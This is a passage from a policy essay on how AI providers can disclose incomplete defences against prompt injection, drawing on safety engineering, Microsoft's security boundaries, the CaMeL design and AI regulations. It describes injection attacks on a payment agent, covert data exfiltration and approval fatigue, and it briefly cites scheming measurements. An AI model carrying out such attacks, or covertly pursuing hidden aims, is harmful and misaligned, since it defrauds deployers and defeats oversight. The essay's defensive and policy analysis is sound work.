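The calculation for the reactor works because valves jam more or less at random. Design mistakes lead to what Rausand calls systematic failures, which have a definite cause and recur until someone changes the design, the procedures or whatever else is at fault. If a programmer sets the shut-off pressure too high, the function will fail every time the pressure ends up between the correct value and the wrong one. The failure rate then depends on how often that happens, and a rate from one plant applies to another only if the two operate in similar ways. Such a rate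 is even less informative when an attacker chooses the inputs.

This is a serious objection to disclosing only a single rate. The standard controls design mistakes by setting requirements for how people work. A higher SIL requires more care from developers as well as a lower probability of failure. Developers must document each step at every level, but the documentation has to be more effective at SIL 3 and 4 than at SIL 1. For software, the standard strongly recommends automated checks of error-prone code at SIL 3 and 4, and developers who omit them must explain why. Independent assessors then review the work. MIL-STD-882E likewise sets a "level of rigor" for analysing and testing software.

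Lundteigen acknowledges that PFD does not cover every type of failure. The *PDS Method Handbook* (Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues, 2009) describes a method for calculating a more complete figure that includes software failures and human error. That figure is harder to justify because the evidence on software and human error is weaker than the evidence on valves. Following the process requirements carefully makes mistakes less likely, but it does not show how many remain.

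This answer is harder still to apply to AI. According to Lundteigen, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which was still current in July 2026, does not permit AI in safety functions. Developers are supposed to write an explicit specification and keep the software simple enough to verify fully, but a trained model gets much of its behaviour from data. A 2024 technical report from ISO and IEC suggests some ways to use AI in safety functions, and the two bodies are developing it into a standard.

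In the 1980s, many engineers doubted that programmable controllers could replace electrical relays in safety systems, because software was harder to understand and could hide faults for years. Industry then worked out safe ways to use them, and the first edition of IEC 61508 followed in 1998. But those controllers ran programs that people had written and could inspect line by line. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus for the most capable AI systems and notes that most AI risk standards predate them. A standard therefore cannot yet list the steps that would make a model's resistance to prompt injection trustworthy, as IEC 61508 does for conventional software.

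A provider can avoid much of this problem by keeping the safety function outside the model. IEC 61508 distinguishes the system that runs a plant from the safety function that steps in when that system goes wrong. In the payment agent, the model corresponds to the system that runs the plant, and the cap is the safety function. Each time an attacker makes the agent attempt an excessive payment, the cap has to act, which the standard calls a demand. Developers can specify and test the cap like any other code, and the filter's miss rate affects only how often demands occur.

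### Safety cases and recorded doubts

Some harms have no equivalent of the cap, because ordinary code can add up payments but can't reliably tell a chemistry student's question from a poisoner's. For these harms, the developer of a general-purpose model has to rely on several imperfect protections and argue that together they are enough.

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the UK nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram, with the main claim at the top, supporting claims below it, and evidence such as test results at the bottom. In one common notation, they can mark claims that still lack support and claims that come with a statement of confidence.

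Many engineers also record specific reasons to doubt a claim, which they call defeaters. Suppose the provider of the payment agent claims that its filter misses at most 1% of hostile emails. A reviewer might object that the people who wrote the test emails did not know how the filter worked. The provider could run new tests with people who did, or it could leave the doubt open and explain that the agent is acceptable anyway because the cap limits the loss. In both cases a later reader can see the weak point and what the provider did about it, which the 1% figure alone would not show.

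A safety case can also become a formality. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", where people write the argument to justify a decision they have already made. They criticise much of the work on safety cases for advanced AI because it concentrates on testing a finished model. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that tests are only part of the evidence.

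Their worked example concerns the risk that a language model will help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It has three steps:

1. The model has this ability because its training data includes relevant information. The data is too large for the developer to remove all of it.
2. The developer trains the model on people's ratings of its answers, so that it learns to refuse dangerous requests. This method is imperfect, so some risk remains.
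3. To reduce that risk, the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.

The "risk owner", the person or body responsible for the decision, then accepts that the second step, training on people's ratings, can also make a model more likely to flatter its users.

The example is useful because each protection responds to a stated weakness in the one before, and someone takes responsibility for the remaining risk. But it is incomplete as a disclosure. Both forms of training only make failures less frequent, and the example does not estimate how often dangerous answers would still get through after the third step. The only risk the owner explicitly accepts is flattery, which is much less serious than help with a weapon.

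Feakins and colleagues do cite a figure for another risk, scheming, in which a model covertly pursues hidden aims. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, used deliberative alignment to cut a measure of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. The developer might accept the remaining scheming as residual risk. An engineer used to IEC 61508 would want to know how many times a year the model would face situations like those in the tests.

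Multiplying probability by severity also fails for the worst outcomes. If the harm is human extinction, its severity seems infinite, and so does the risk, however small the probability. Feakins and colleagues propose the British principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which the risk owner may stop reducing the risk when further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. But if the harm is infinite, no cost of reducing the risk would be too high, and the owner could never stop. To use the principle, a developer would have to put a finite value on the harm, and the safety case should state that value so that others can dispute it.

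## Stating which protections are boundaries, as security engineers do

An email filter's failure rate is less dependable than a shut-off valve's, because an attacker can search for an email the filter misses and send it to every company that uses the filter. Security engineers therefore want a vendor to state which protections should hold against someone who keeps trying and which only make an attack harder.

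In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) argues that "in application security 99% is a failing grade". If websites' protections against SQL injection failed 1% of the time, attackers would find that 1% and break in almost at once.

The company that installs the payment agent has to decide whether to let it pay anyone at all, so it needs to know what will still hold after an attacker has taken control of the model. It can learn this from the payment cap but not from the filter's miss rate. A claim about a cap is also easier to disprove, because a single payment of $501 would show that the $500 limit had failed, whereas an occasional missed email is consistent with a 1% miss rate.

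### What Microsoft undertakes to fix

Microsoft has published labels of this sort for Windows since 2018. The Microsoft Security Response Center (2018) published its criteria so that people who report flaws can better tell whether the company will fix them.

Microsoft's current version, last revised in October 2024, lists ten security boundaries. A security boundary separates the code and data of parties with different levels of trust, such as two people with accounts on one computer. Microsoft treats some security features, such as disk encryption, the same way. It lists defence-in-depth features separately because they add protection but may have limits by design.

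| Label | Example | Purpose | Does Microsoft plan to fix a bypass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security boundary | User accounts | One user cannot read or change another's data without permission. | Yes |
| Security feature | BitLocker disk encryption | Nobody can read the encrypted data while the computer is off. | Yes |
| Defence-in-depth feature | Address space layout randomization | Attackers cannot predict where a program keeps things in memory. | Not by default |
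| Named non-boundary | Administrators and the kernel, the core of Windows | None, since administrators can already turn off security features. | Not by default |

When someone reports a flaw, Microsoft asks whether it defeats the purpose of a boundary or security feature, and whether it is severe enough. If both are true, the company intends to issue a security update or guidance for affected versions it still supports. Otherwise, by default, it will only consider fixing the flaw in the next version of Windows.

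This promise is limited, since Microsoft intends to fix flaws "where commercially reasonable" and reserves the right to leave any of them unfixed. A protection labeled a boundary can still have vulnerabilities, but by using the label, Microsoft accepts that a serious one is a defect it should repair.

User Account Control, the Windows prompt that asks for permission before a program changes the whole system, is only a defence-in-depth feature. According to Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, one public collection lists 81 ways to bypass it. Microsoft fixed some in major updates, but others still worked on Windows 11 when the team wrote about them, and malware regularly used known bypasses.

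Microsoft then developed a stricter alternative, Administrator Protection. *Evolving the Windows User Model* (spoofy, 2025), a post on a Microsoft blog, describes the feature's main aim as a strong security boundary between ordinary and administrator use. A researcher at Google Project Zero (2026) found nine ways around it, and Microsoft has fixed all nine. The comparison doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of calling a protection a boundary, because the researcher found at least one of the nine before the feature's release, when any vendor would want to fix it.

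Several of Microsoft's rules would suit AI products. A component is a boundary only if Microsoft lists it as one, so users don't have to guess about unlisted components. Microsoft also names components that people often mistake for boundaries, and sometimes suggests an alternative. For example, Windows Server Containers keep programs apart but share one kernel, so Microsoft recommends Hyper-V containers for running programs for customers who might attack each other.

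When one protection depends on another, the vendor promises no more for the first than for the second. Shielded virtual machines protect data from a malicious administrator only if that administrator cannot take over the kernel. Microsoft does not promise to prevent such a takeover, so it does not promise to fix bypasses of shielded virtual machines either. By the same rule, the payment agent's cap would not be a boundary if it applied only to payments that a language model had classified as risky.

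The duty to fix bypasses also discourages providers from overstating their protections. A provider that called its email filter a boundary would have to fix every bypass, and attackers can always try a new wording. But a provider could avoid the duty by calling every protection defence in depth. A standard could prevent this by requiring the provider to name the boundary that limits each serious harm, or to state that there is none.

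### Sorting the defences of AI agents

In the December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy". Security engineers use this term for a program that an attacker tricks into using rights the attacker lacks. For example, a stranger who cannot pay invoices from the company's account can write to the payment agent and try to trick it into paying one.

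Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because they do not distinguish instructions from data.

David C therefore wants designers to assume that an attacker could use any tool the model can use, and to concentrate on limiting the system's actions with deterministic safeguards that do not rely on a language model. If the remaining risk is still too high, a language model may be the wrong choice. Buyers should be wary of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and look for vendors who understand how their products reduce it.

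The post also recommends that a model reading someone's text should have no more rights than that person. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude the payment agent, since the people who send invoices have no right to pay them. The company could relax the rule by letting the agent pay only bank accounts that staff have approved, and rely on the cap to limit what could still go wrong.

The NCSC published interim guidance on agents in August 2026. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, reports that organisations should first decide how much autonomy an agent needs, and should not rely on safety features built into the model. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reports that the guidance also calls for tight access controls, human oversight and sandboxing, which means running the agent in a closed-off environment.

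In July 2025, Microsoft sorted its defences against indirect prompt injection into probabilistic and deterministic ones. A deterministic defence guarantees that a particular attack will fail, even if the system's language model behaves unpredictably.

The probabilistic protections include carefully written standing instructions, a classifier called Prompt Shields, and Spotlighting, which marks outside text so the model can recognise it. One version of Spotlighting puts a special character between the words of that text.

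The deterministic group includes access permissions and blocks on known ways of getting data out. For example, an injected instruction could make the model display an image whose web address contains the user's private data. When the user's browser requested the image, it would send that data to the attacker. After an outside researcher reported this trick, Microsoft blocked it in code.

That guarantee covers only one route. Microsoft lists others, including links the user clicks and tools the agent uses. A provider that labels a defence "deterministic" therefore has to name the attack that the defence rules out.

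Microsoft prefers deterministic defences but does not expect them to work everywhere, because nobody yet has a deterministic way to detect prompt injection. It designs its systems so that an injection can succeed without harming customers, and compares this approach with address space layout randomization and similar protections. Under its Windows criteria, Microsoft classifies those protections as defence-in-depth features and does not promise to fix bypasses of them. A customer could reasonably ask which of the AI defences come with a stronger promise.

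Microsoft says which AI attacks it treats as vulnerabilities. A prompt injection counts only if it has a security impact, such as leaked data or an action the user did not intend. An email that got past Prompt Shields but only changed the tone of a summary would not count.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly distinguishes enforced controls, such as a payment threshold, from advisory checks, such as a second model that reviews an action and recommends that a person look at it. OpenAI advises companies never to rely on advisory checks alone to prevent effects that must not happen automatically.

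### How a boundary around an agent works

A reference monitor can limit an agent's actions by checking each one against a policy before it takes effect. *ConfGuard* (2026), which describes a monitor for industrial maintenance agents, says the dominant pattern of defence is a deterministic policy outside the model.

The idea of a reference monitor dates from the 1970s. Narisetty and colleagues explain that the monitor must check every action, resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify. The payment service fails the first requirement if the agent has another way to pay.

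The policy should follow the principle of least privilege, giving the agent only the rights its task requires. A spending limit alone does not achieve this. In one of OpenAI's examples, an invoice agent notices that a software subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The rules may allow both the supplier and the amount, but the renewal commits the company to a contract, which was not part of the agent's task.

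The monitor may also need information about where data came from, because an account number that staff typed in can look just like one the agent copied from a stranger's email. Taint tracking deals with this by labelling outside data as untrusted and passing the label on to anything derived from it.

CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, combines these ideas. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal for a system with two models. The privileged model plans the work and can use tools but never receives outside text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools.

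That earlier design could let an attacker change where data was sent. Suppose a user asks the system to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. If an attacker hid instructions in the notes, the quarantined model might return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the system would send the document there.

CaMeL keeps track of where such answers came from. Willison illustrates this with a user who wants the system to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

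1. The privileged model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, starts to run the program. It fetches the email and marks it as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address.
4. The interpreter marks the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
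5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the policy. If the address is one that the user's policies already trust, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, the system can ask the user to approve it.

The privileged model writes the program before either model reads the email. Hidden text in the email might change the address, but it cannot add a step that forwards the whole inbox, so CaMeL can block that attack without detecting it.

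CaMeL's protection is only as good as its policies. If hidden text replaced Bob's address with that of another trusted contact, the reminder could go to the wrong person without breaking a rule. Users have to write and maintain the policies, and those who receive too many approval requests may start approving all of them. The agent is also somewhat less useful with CaMeL, completing 77% of the tasks in one benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

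The CaMeL paper shows that private data can also leak indirectly. Microsoft describes one way this can happen in agents generally. If an attacker can see whether an agent has used a tool, injected text can tell the agent to use the tool or not depending on each bit of a secret, which reveals the secret one bit at a time.

This approach is hardest to apply when outside text has to determine the action. The payment agent, for example, has to get the amount from the invoice. A policy could require the account number to belong to an approved supplier, but a dishonest supplier could still overcharge the company up to the cap.

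Later designs address other gaps. In *Trident* (2026), a separate model writes the policy for each task. It receives only the user's request, standing rules and descriptions of the tools, so hidden text in an email cannot make it loosen the policy.

*Tether* (2026) covers agents that type commands into a computer's terminal. Earlier monitors rely on each action having a known meaning, such as paying $300 to a named account. A typed command can be much harder to interpret, so Tether first infers what the command will do and then applies formally verified rules. If that inference is wrong, even perfect rules could let a harmful command through, so a provider should disclose the reliability of each step separately.

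A hijacked agent can keep asking for approval until a tired reviewer makes a mistake, so human approval is not a boundary, even though nothing happens until someone agrees. In simulations by Aljumaily and colleagues, approval without a monitor failed against such an agent. Automatically refusing further requests after a fixed number would limit the attacker's chances.

### Weaknesses that only a stronger attacker can use

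A protection may hold against most attackers but fail against one with enough skill and time. The Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, defines attack potential as the effort needed to exploit a weakness, which depends partly on the attacker's expertise, resources and motivation.

An exploitable vulnerability is a weakness that attackers can use to violate the product's security requirements in its operational environment. A residual vulnerability is one that they cannot exploit there, but an attacker with greater attack potential than anticipated could. These definitions come from the 2022 edition of the ISO/IEC standard. The newer edition, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), has updated terminology.

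Suppose the provider designs the payment service to withstand ordinary fraudsters, and a tester finds that two precisely timed payments can exceed the cap. If only a specialist with months to spare could exploit this, it is a residual vulnerability. A small firm with $20,000 in its account might accept the weakness, but a bank that expects more capable attackers might not.

Evaluators do not have to report every such weakness. Under the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2020), for example, they need to report only those that require an attack potential one level above what the evaluation covers to exploit.

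A provider of an AI agent could similarly state what kind of attacker each protection should withstand. The statement can become outdated even if the product doesn't change, because a beginner can copy an expert's attack once it is public. A residual vulnerability then becomes exploitable, so the provider should date the disclosure and revise it when a working attack becomes public.

### Filters under their own heading

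Labels can also mislead a deployer, who might read that a filter is "not a boundary", decide it is useless, and turn it off to avoid false alarms. This would be a mistake even with a good cap. When Aljumaily and colleagues simulated adding filters to their strictest monitor, the success rate of single attacks fell from about 4% to under 1%, although the worst case did not change.

Dismissing filters would do more damage where no boundary exists, as with dangerous chemistry advice. Even where boundaries are possible, making them strict enough to provide all the protection could leave the agent unable to do its job.

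*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends using deterministic and probabilistic controls together and describes them under separate headings. A disclosure could likewise list deterministic controls as "boundaries" and probabilistic ones as "filters". For each boundary, the provider would state the limit, its conditions of use, the attacker it should withstand, and what the provider will do if someone gets past it. For each filter, the provider would give the test attacks, the miss rate, and how often it updates the filter.

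A vendor can invest in a protection without calling it a boundary. Microsoft continues to improve many of the defence-in-depth features in Windows, and pays researchers who find ways around some of them.

Separate headings would also make a missing boundary easier to notice. A provider might report that its filter misses only 0.1% of attempts to steal documents. If nothing limits how many documents the agent can send out, the provider would also have to write "none" under "boundaries". A deployer who saw that could deny the agent access to confidential files.

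## The case for publishing less

An attacker who sees "none" under "boundaries" could also choose that product because a hijacked agent could send out every file it can reach. Some people therefore think certain facts about incomplete mitigations should go only to regulators, auditors, and customers who have agreed to keep them confidential.

On this view, a deployer needs to know enough to set the product up safely, and an auditor needs enough to check the provider's claims. Nobody else needs a list of the attacks that the mitigations fail to stop. Withholding a fact also leaves the provider free to publish it later, while publication can't be undone.

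People who hold this view do not necessarily want new secrecy laws. In *Protecting Sensitive Information*, Boyd (2011) asks scientists, journalists and the public to treat restraint in the most sensitive areas as a voluntary civic duty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes similar restraint with AI products, some of which are available only to vetted organisations in fields such as cybersecurity and biological research.

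### When disclosure helps security

Security engineers like to say that there is no security through obscurity, but a Second World War slogan warned that "loose lips sink ships". Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, set out to explain when each is right. The model asks how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders, which gives four cases:

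| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Open source: publish | Public domain: publishing makes little difference |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing: tell selected defenders | Military: keep it secret |

Computer security often differs from military security because attackers can try again. A hidden minefield is most effective against the first soldiers to reach it. Hackers can probe a firewall or a mass-market program repeatedly with little effort and learn from each attempt, so a secret weakness does not stay secret for long.

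How much a published example would help a fraudster get past the payment agent's email filter depends on where the fraudster can practise. If each new wording has a 1% chance of getting through, finding one that works takes 100 attempts on average. A fraudster who can buy the agent and test it at home might do that in an afternoon, so a published example would save little time. If only one company uses the filter, the fraudster has to send it those 100 emails for real, and a published example would reduce the chance that somebody notices.

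Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, objected that defenders cannot easily estimate how much an attacker learns from each attempt. A defender who guesses too low will rely on a secret that attackers have already worked out. Swire agreed in a reply that this is often hard to estimate.

### A flaw that nobody can patch

In Swire's model, the case for open disclosure assumes that disclosure gives attackers little help, improves the design of defences, and spreads those defences to other people. Ordinary software flaws often fit these assumptions. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020, *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*).

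In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system, building by building, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible for publishing the method. Prompt injection is a similar problem because the weakness lies in how language models work.

For prompt injection, the assumption that attackers already know what would be published holds for only some facts. Fraudsters already know that email filters miss some attacks, but an example of an email that gets through would be new to many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication is most helpful to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use an idea but not to discover it.

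Publishing a working email would also do little to improve the filter's design, because attackers could reword it. Knowledge of a detector can even help people evade it. The team behind Grover, a program that writes fake news articles, also had a system to detect them. When they removed the articles it caught, the rest were harder to detect, unless the system could train on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a reason not to make detectors freely available.

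The assumption about spreading defences holds up better. There is no patch to spread, but a deployer who learns that the filter fails can cap payments without seeing the email that got through. Similarly, the manager of a building with master keys could fit a separate lock to the room with the safe without knowing how to make the master key. A provider can therefore disclose the kind of failure and withhold the method. Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, made this point against Swire's opening paradox, noting that supporters of disclosure do not want to reveal everything.

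Disclosure also weakens bounding controls less than it weakens filters. A fraudster who learns that the agent's limit is $500 can ask for $499, but still can't take more than $2,000 a day.

Evidence from conventional software supports some caution. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on flaws that researchers had disclosed fully with attacks on flaws they had disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure led to earlier attacks on more targets but did not change the total volume of attacks. Attackers can also keep adapting published code long after its release. Copycat versions of Mirai, a program that takes over internet-connected devices, appeared after its source code became public, and SecurityWeek was still reporting new variants in June 2019.

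Even a bare statement that a mitigation is incomplete can attract attackers. Stewart and Cross (2013) reviewed years of data on flaws already under attack and warned that news of a successful attack can lead to more attacks. This risk matters for a newly discovered kind of attack, but much less for prompt injection in general, which is already widely known.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication harms security in a significant fraction of AI cases. But they write about research that people could misuse, such as voice cloning, which criminals used to impersonate a chief executive by phone. Defending against that may mean changing how people recognise each other, whereas a payment cap takes a few lines of code. They also leave out benefits other than security, such as being able to hold a company to account.

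### Telling the vendor first

Security researchers already have a way to delay publishing the details of a flaw and choose who receives them. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the vendor, the vendor prepares a fix, and the details become public after a set period. One researcher interviewed by Shevlane and Dafoe said the delay is usually about a month. If the flaw affects several vendors, a coordinator such as the CERT centre at Carnegie Mellon University can involve the others.

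AI companies apply this system unevenly. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Nine allow public disclosure and eight coordinate with other organisations, but only three let the reporter stay anonymous. Many AI researchers did not know where to report a flaw, and some people post theirs on social media. The same attack can work on several companies' models, but whoever finds it often has to fill in a different form for each company. Longpre and colleagues built a tool that can send one report to all of them.

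Many vendors have no clear procedure for handling reports of AI flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that only 46, about 17%, encouraged such reports. Some of those 46 accepted them only through a separate channel, without a reward. The most common approach was to leave an older security policy unchanged.

Like the FDA's deadlines for medical-device flaws, this delay assumes that a fix is possible. For prompt injection, a standard could instead give the provider time to warn deployers and help them limit the harm. The provider would then publish the kind of failure and the recommended limit, but not the working attack. If the provider could wait for a complete fix before disclosing anything, it might never have to publish.

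### Disclosure as an excuse

Disclosing a problem can also make the person who discloses it behave worse. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) demonstrated this in an experiment with jars of coins, and Cain's dissertation of the same name gives the details.

In the experiment, 147 students served as either advisors or estimators. In each of six rounds, the advisors examined a jar of coins closely and wrote down a suggested value. Each estimator received one suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and guessed its value. The jars held between $10.01 and $27.06 and averaged $18.16.

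Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. One group of advisors also earned more when the guesses were accurate, and the estimators knew this. The other advisors had a conflict of interest because they earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Only half of these advisors' reports carried a prominent note about their pay.

| Average per jar | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
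|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus advisor's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Advisor's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisors' exaggeration. Estimators who read the note seemed to discount the advice more, but not by enough to offset the exaggeration, and the difference in discounting was not statistically significant. Their errors were larger, and that difference was significant. They also earned less and the advisors earned more, but both differences narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.052 and p = 0.07, respectively).

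The jars were an awkward test because students tended to undervalue the coins, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the true value. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore therefore ran another experiment with 261 people, who estimated the sale prices of four houses. Advisors with a hidden conflict suggested $236,137 on average, while those who had to disclose it by hand suggested $255,394. A later direct replication also found that disclosure led advisors to exaggerate more, but that it had little or no effect on how recipients used the advice. Across the original and the replication, recipients still earned less with disclosure.

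The result is therefore fairly solid for advisors in this setting, but the reason for it is less certain. Advisors may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect. They may also feel that giving a warning entitles them to mislead. Psychologists call this moral licensing, where a good deed makes a later bad one feel acceptable. *Moral Licensing* (Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) repeated a random sample of experiments on this idea and found the effect in only 8% of the replications, compared with 73% of the original findings.

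Whether participants were being watched may explain part of the gap. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (2025) combined 115 experiments and, after correcting for publication bias, found licensing only when other people were watching. A company that publishes a disclosure also has an audience, but the experiments tested individuals, so the result may not apply to companies.

Disclosure does not always worsen advice. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that it could reduce bias where advisors thought the norm was to put clients first. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) replies that many experiments with encouraging results make it unrealistically obvious that the advisor is lying. But an extract in Decision Science News' *Honesty, No longer the best policy?* shows that even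 the 2005 article did not present its finding as a general rule.

An AI provider could behave like the advisors and, after writing that no filter is perfect, feel free to sell a poor one or leave out the cap. A standard can make this harder by requiring the provider to reduce the risk before disclosing what remains, as medical-device rules do. It can also specify the test used to measure the miss rate and have an outsider check the result, whereas the advisors could write any number they liked. Robertson repeated and extended the coin experiment and found that disclosure improved laypeople's performance when unbiased advisors were also available.

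The form of the disclosure matters too. Estimators could not learn from the note about pay how many dollars to subtract. Readers told that the agent cannot pay more than $2,000 a day do not need to make such a correction, provided the statement is true.

### People who cannot act on it

Cain and colleagues describe a patient whose doctor recommends a drug and adds that its maker sponsors the doctor's research. The patient has a reason to doubt the advice but no way to judge the drug. In six experiments, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that disclosure burdened the people it was meant to protect. It can lower trust in the advice and still increase the pressure to follow it, because the recipient knows what the advisor stands to gain and may feel awkward about refusing.

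An accounts clerk who reads that the agent "may follow hidden instructions" still can't see invisible characters in an email, and people often ignore warnings anyway. A supplier whose bank details are in the inbox may not know that the agent exists. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that letting users "decide for themselves" does not empower them when they have no good solution to choose.

This is a good objection to warning the clerk, but not to telling the finance director, who can lower the cap or stop the agent from paying new suppliers. Swire (2006), in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, made a similar distinction for stolen personal data. After a serious breach, especially one where people could take concrete steps to protect themselves, the company would write to them individually. It would report less serious breaches to a government agency, which could study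 them together.

Even if no one outside the provider can reduce a risk directly, a regulator still needs to know about it because, unlike a deployer's staff, it can require a design change or bar the product from some uses.

### Different contents for different readers

Much of the dispute disappears if a standard stops treating disclosure as a single document. For the payment agent, it could divide the facts like this:

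| Reader | What the provider supplies |
|---|---|
| Public | The filter misses some injected instructions. Ordinary code limits payments. How to report a flaw. |
| Deployers, under agreement | Miss rates for each kind of attack, the exact limits, and the conditions of use. |
| Regulator and auditor | All of the above, the test emails that got through, and a reason for each fact withheld from other readers. |
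| Coordinator and other affected providers | Working attacks that may also succeed against other products. |

Readers don't need passwords or encryption keys, and even supporters of openness would keep those secret. The clerk gets only instructions that a clerk can follow.

The agreement with deployers is the weakest part of this arrangement. Under Swire's conditions, secrecy works best where defenders can prove who they are and someone can order them to act. A provider with ten banks as customers comes close to meeting these conditions, but one with 100,000 small firms does not, because a fraudster could sign up with a credit card and receive the same document. The larger provider should assume that anything it tells all its deployers will reach attackers, and might have to describe attacks to them only in broader categories.

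People will also disagree about which facts are dangerous. *A Call for Self-Restraint in Disclosure of Sensitive Information*, the Federation of American Scientists' response to Boyd, notes that it is often impossible to prove that a piece of information is hazardous. Swire's later article separates security motives for secrecy from competitive ones, and a provider may have both. A provider that has a poor filter or fears lawsuits has reason to call its miss rate sensitive whether or not attackers could use it. Where a law lets providers redact such details, someone independent has to see the original to judge whether the redaction serves security.

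The overall miss rate is the hardest fact to classify as public or confidential. If every provider published one, buyers could compare products, and attackers could look for the weakest. Keeping it confidential would probably hurt buyers more than attackers. A capable attacker can buy a mass-market agent and measure the rate, but a small firm choosing between two agents usually has nobody who could run the test.

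## What AI laws, standards and company frameworks now require

None of the main AI laws and standards would require the payment agent's provider to publish the miss rate of its email filter. Several would require the provider to tell someone that the filter is imperfect, but they differ on who must be told, and some do not apply yet.

| Instrument | Position in December 2026 | Who learns about an incomplete mitigation |
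|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223, a European security standard for AI | Published in December 2025, voluntary | Deployers, who then tell users |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Deployers |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | In use, voluntary | The EU's AI Office in full, the public in summary |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties apply, most others from December 2027 | Users, and authorities once attackers exploit a flaw |
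| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (US) | In use, voluntary | No set reader |
| California's SB 53 | Took effect in January 2026 | The public, with redactions |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | The public, with redactions |

None of the seven requires a provider to separate bounding controls from rate-reducing ones. Two voluntary guides, from Singapore's GovTech and the software-security group OWASP, come closer.

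### Threats that the developer cannot resolve

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) imposes the most direct duty to disclose. A developer that finds a security threat it cannot resolve must tell "System Operators" (roughly, deployers) so that they can account for it in their security planning. The operators must then tell end-users. Prompt injection is a good example of such a threat, and the standard's introduction lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from traditional software.

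Like other standards bodies, ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Providers "shall" tell operators about the threat, but only "should" describe it in detail, including its potential impact and what to do about it. The payment agent's provider could therefore meet the requirement by saying only that its email filter misses some injected instructions.

ETSI also recommends, rather than requires, most of the disclosures a deployer would want. Developers should share their test findings with operators, and their documentation should cover limitations, guardrails and potential failure modes. However, operators must give end-users guidance that highlights limitations and failure modes, and an outside developer must supply "all necessary information" to help them do so, which gives deployers a stronger argument for getting more.

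End-users include employees, so the accounts clerk would receive the warning but could do little with it. The standard does not require anyone to warn the suppliers whose bank details are in the inbox. It only recommends support for people like them during and after a security incident.

ETSI does require some measures that limit harm. For example, an AI system may have only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and developers and operators must assess the risk of granting them. But a provider does not have to tell anyone which of its measures limit harm. ETSI defines guardrails as predefined constraints or rules that limit a system's outputs and behaviours, so one list of guardrails could include both a payment cap and a blocklist of suspicious phrases.

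National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any that conflicted with it. That did not oblige companies to follow it.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's most detailed requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI safety components in some regulated products and systems for sensitive uses such as recruitment. The recruiter's CV-scoring tool, which an applicant can trick with hidden text, would be high-risk, but an agent that pays a company's invoices probably would not.

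The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page requires a provider to reduce risks until the residual risk from each hazard, and from the whole system, "is judged to be acceptable". Measures follow the same order as for medical devices, with information and training for deployers last. That order has the same gap, since training a model to resist hidden instructions could count as a design measure.

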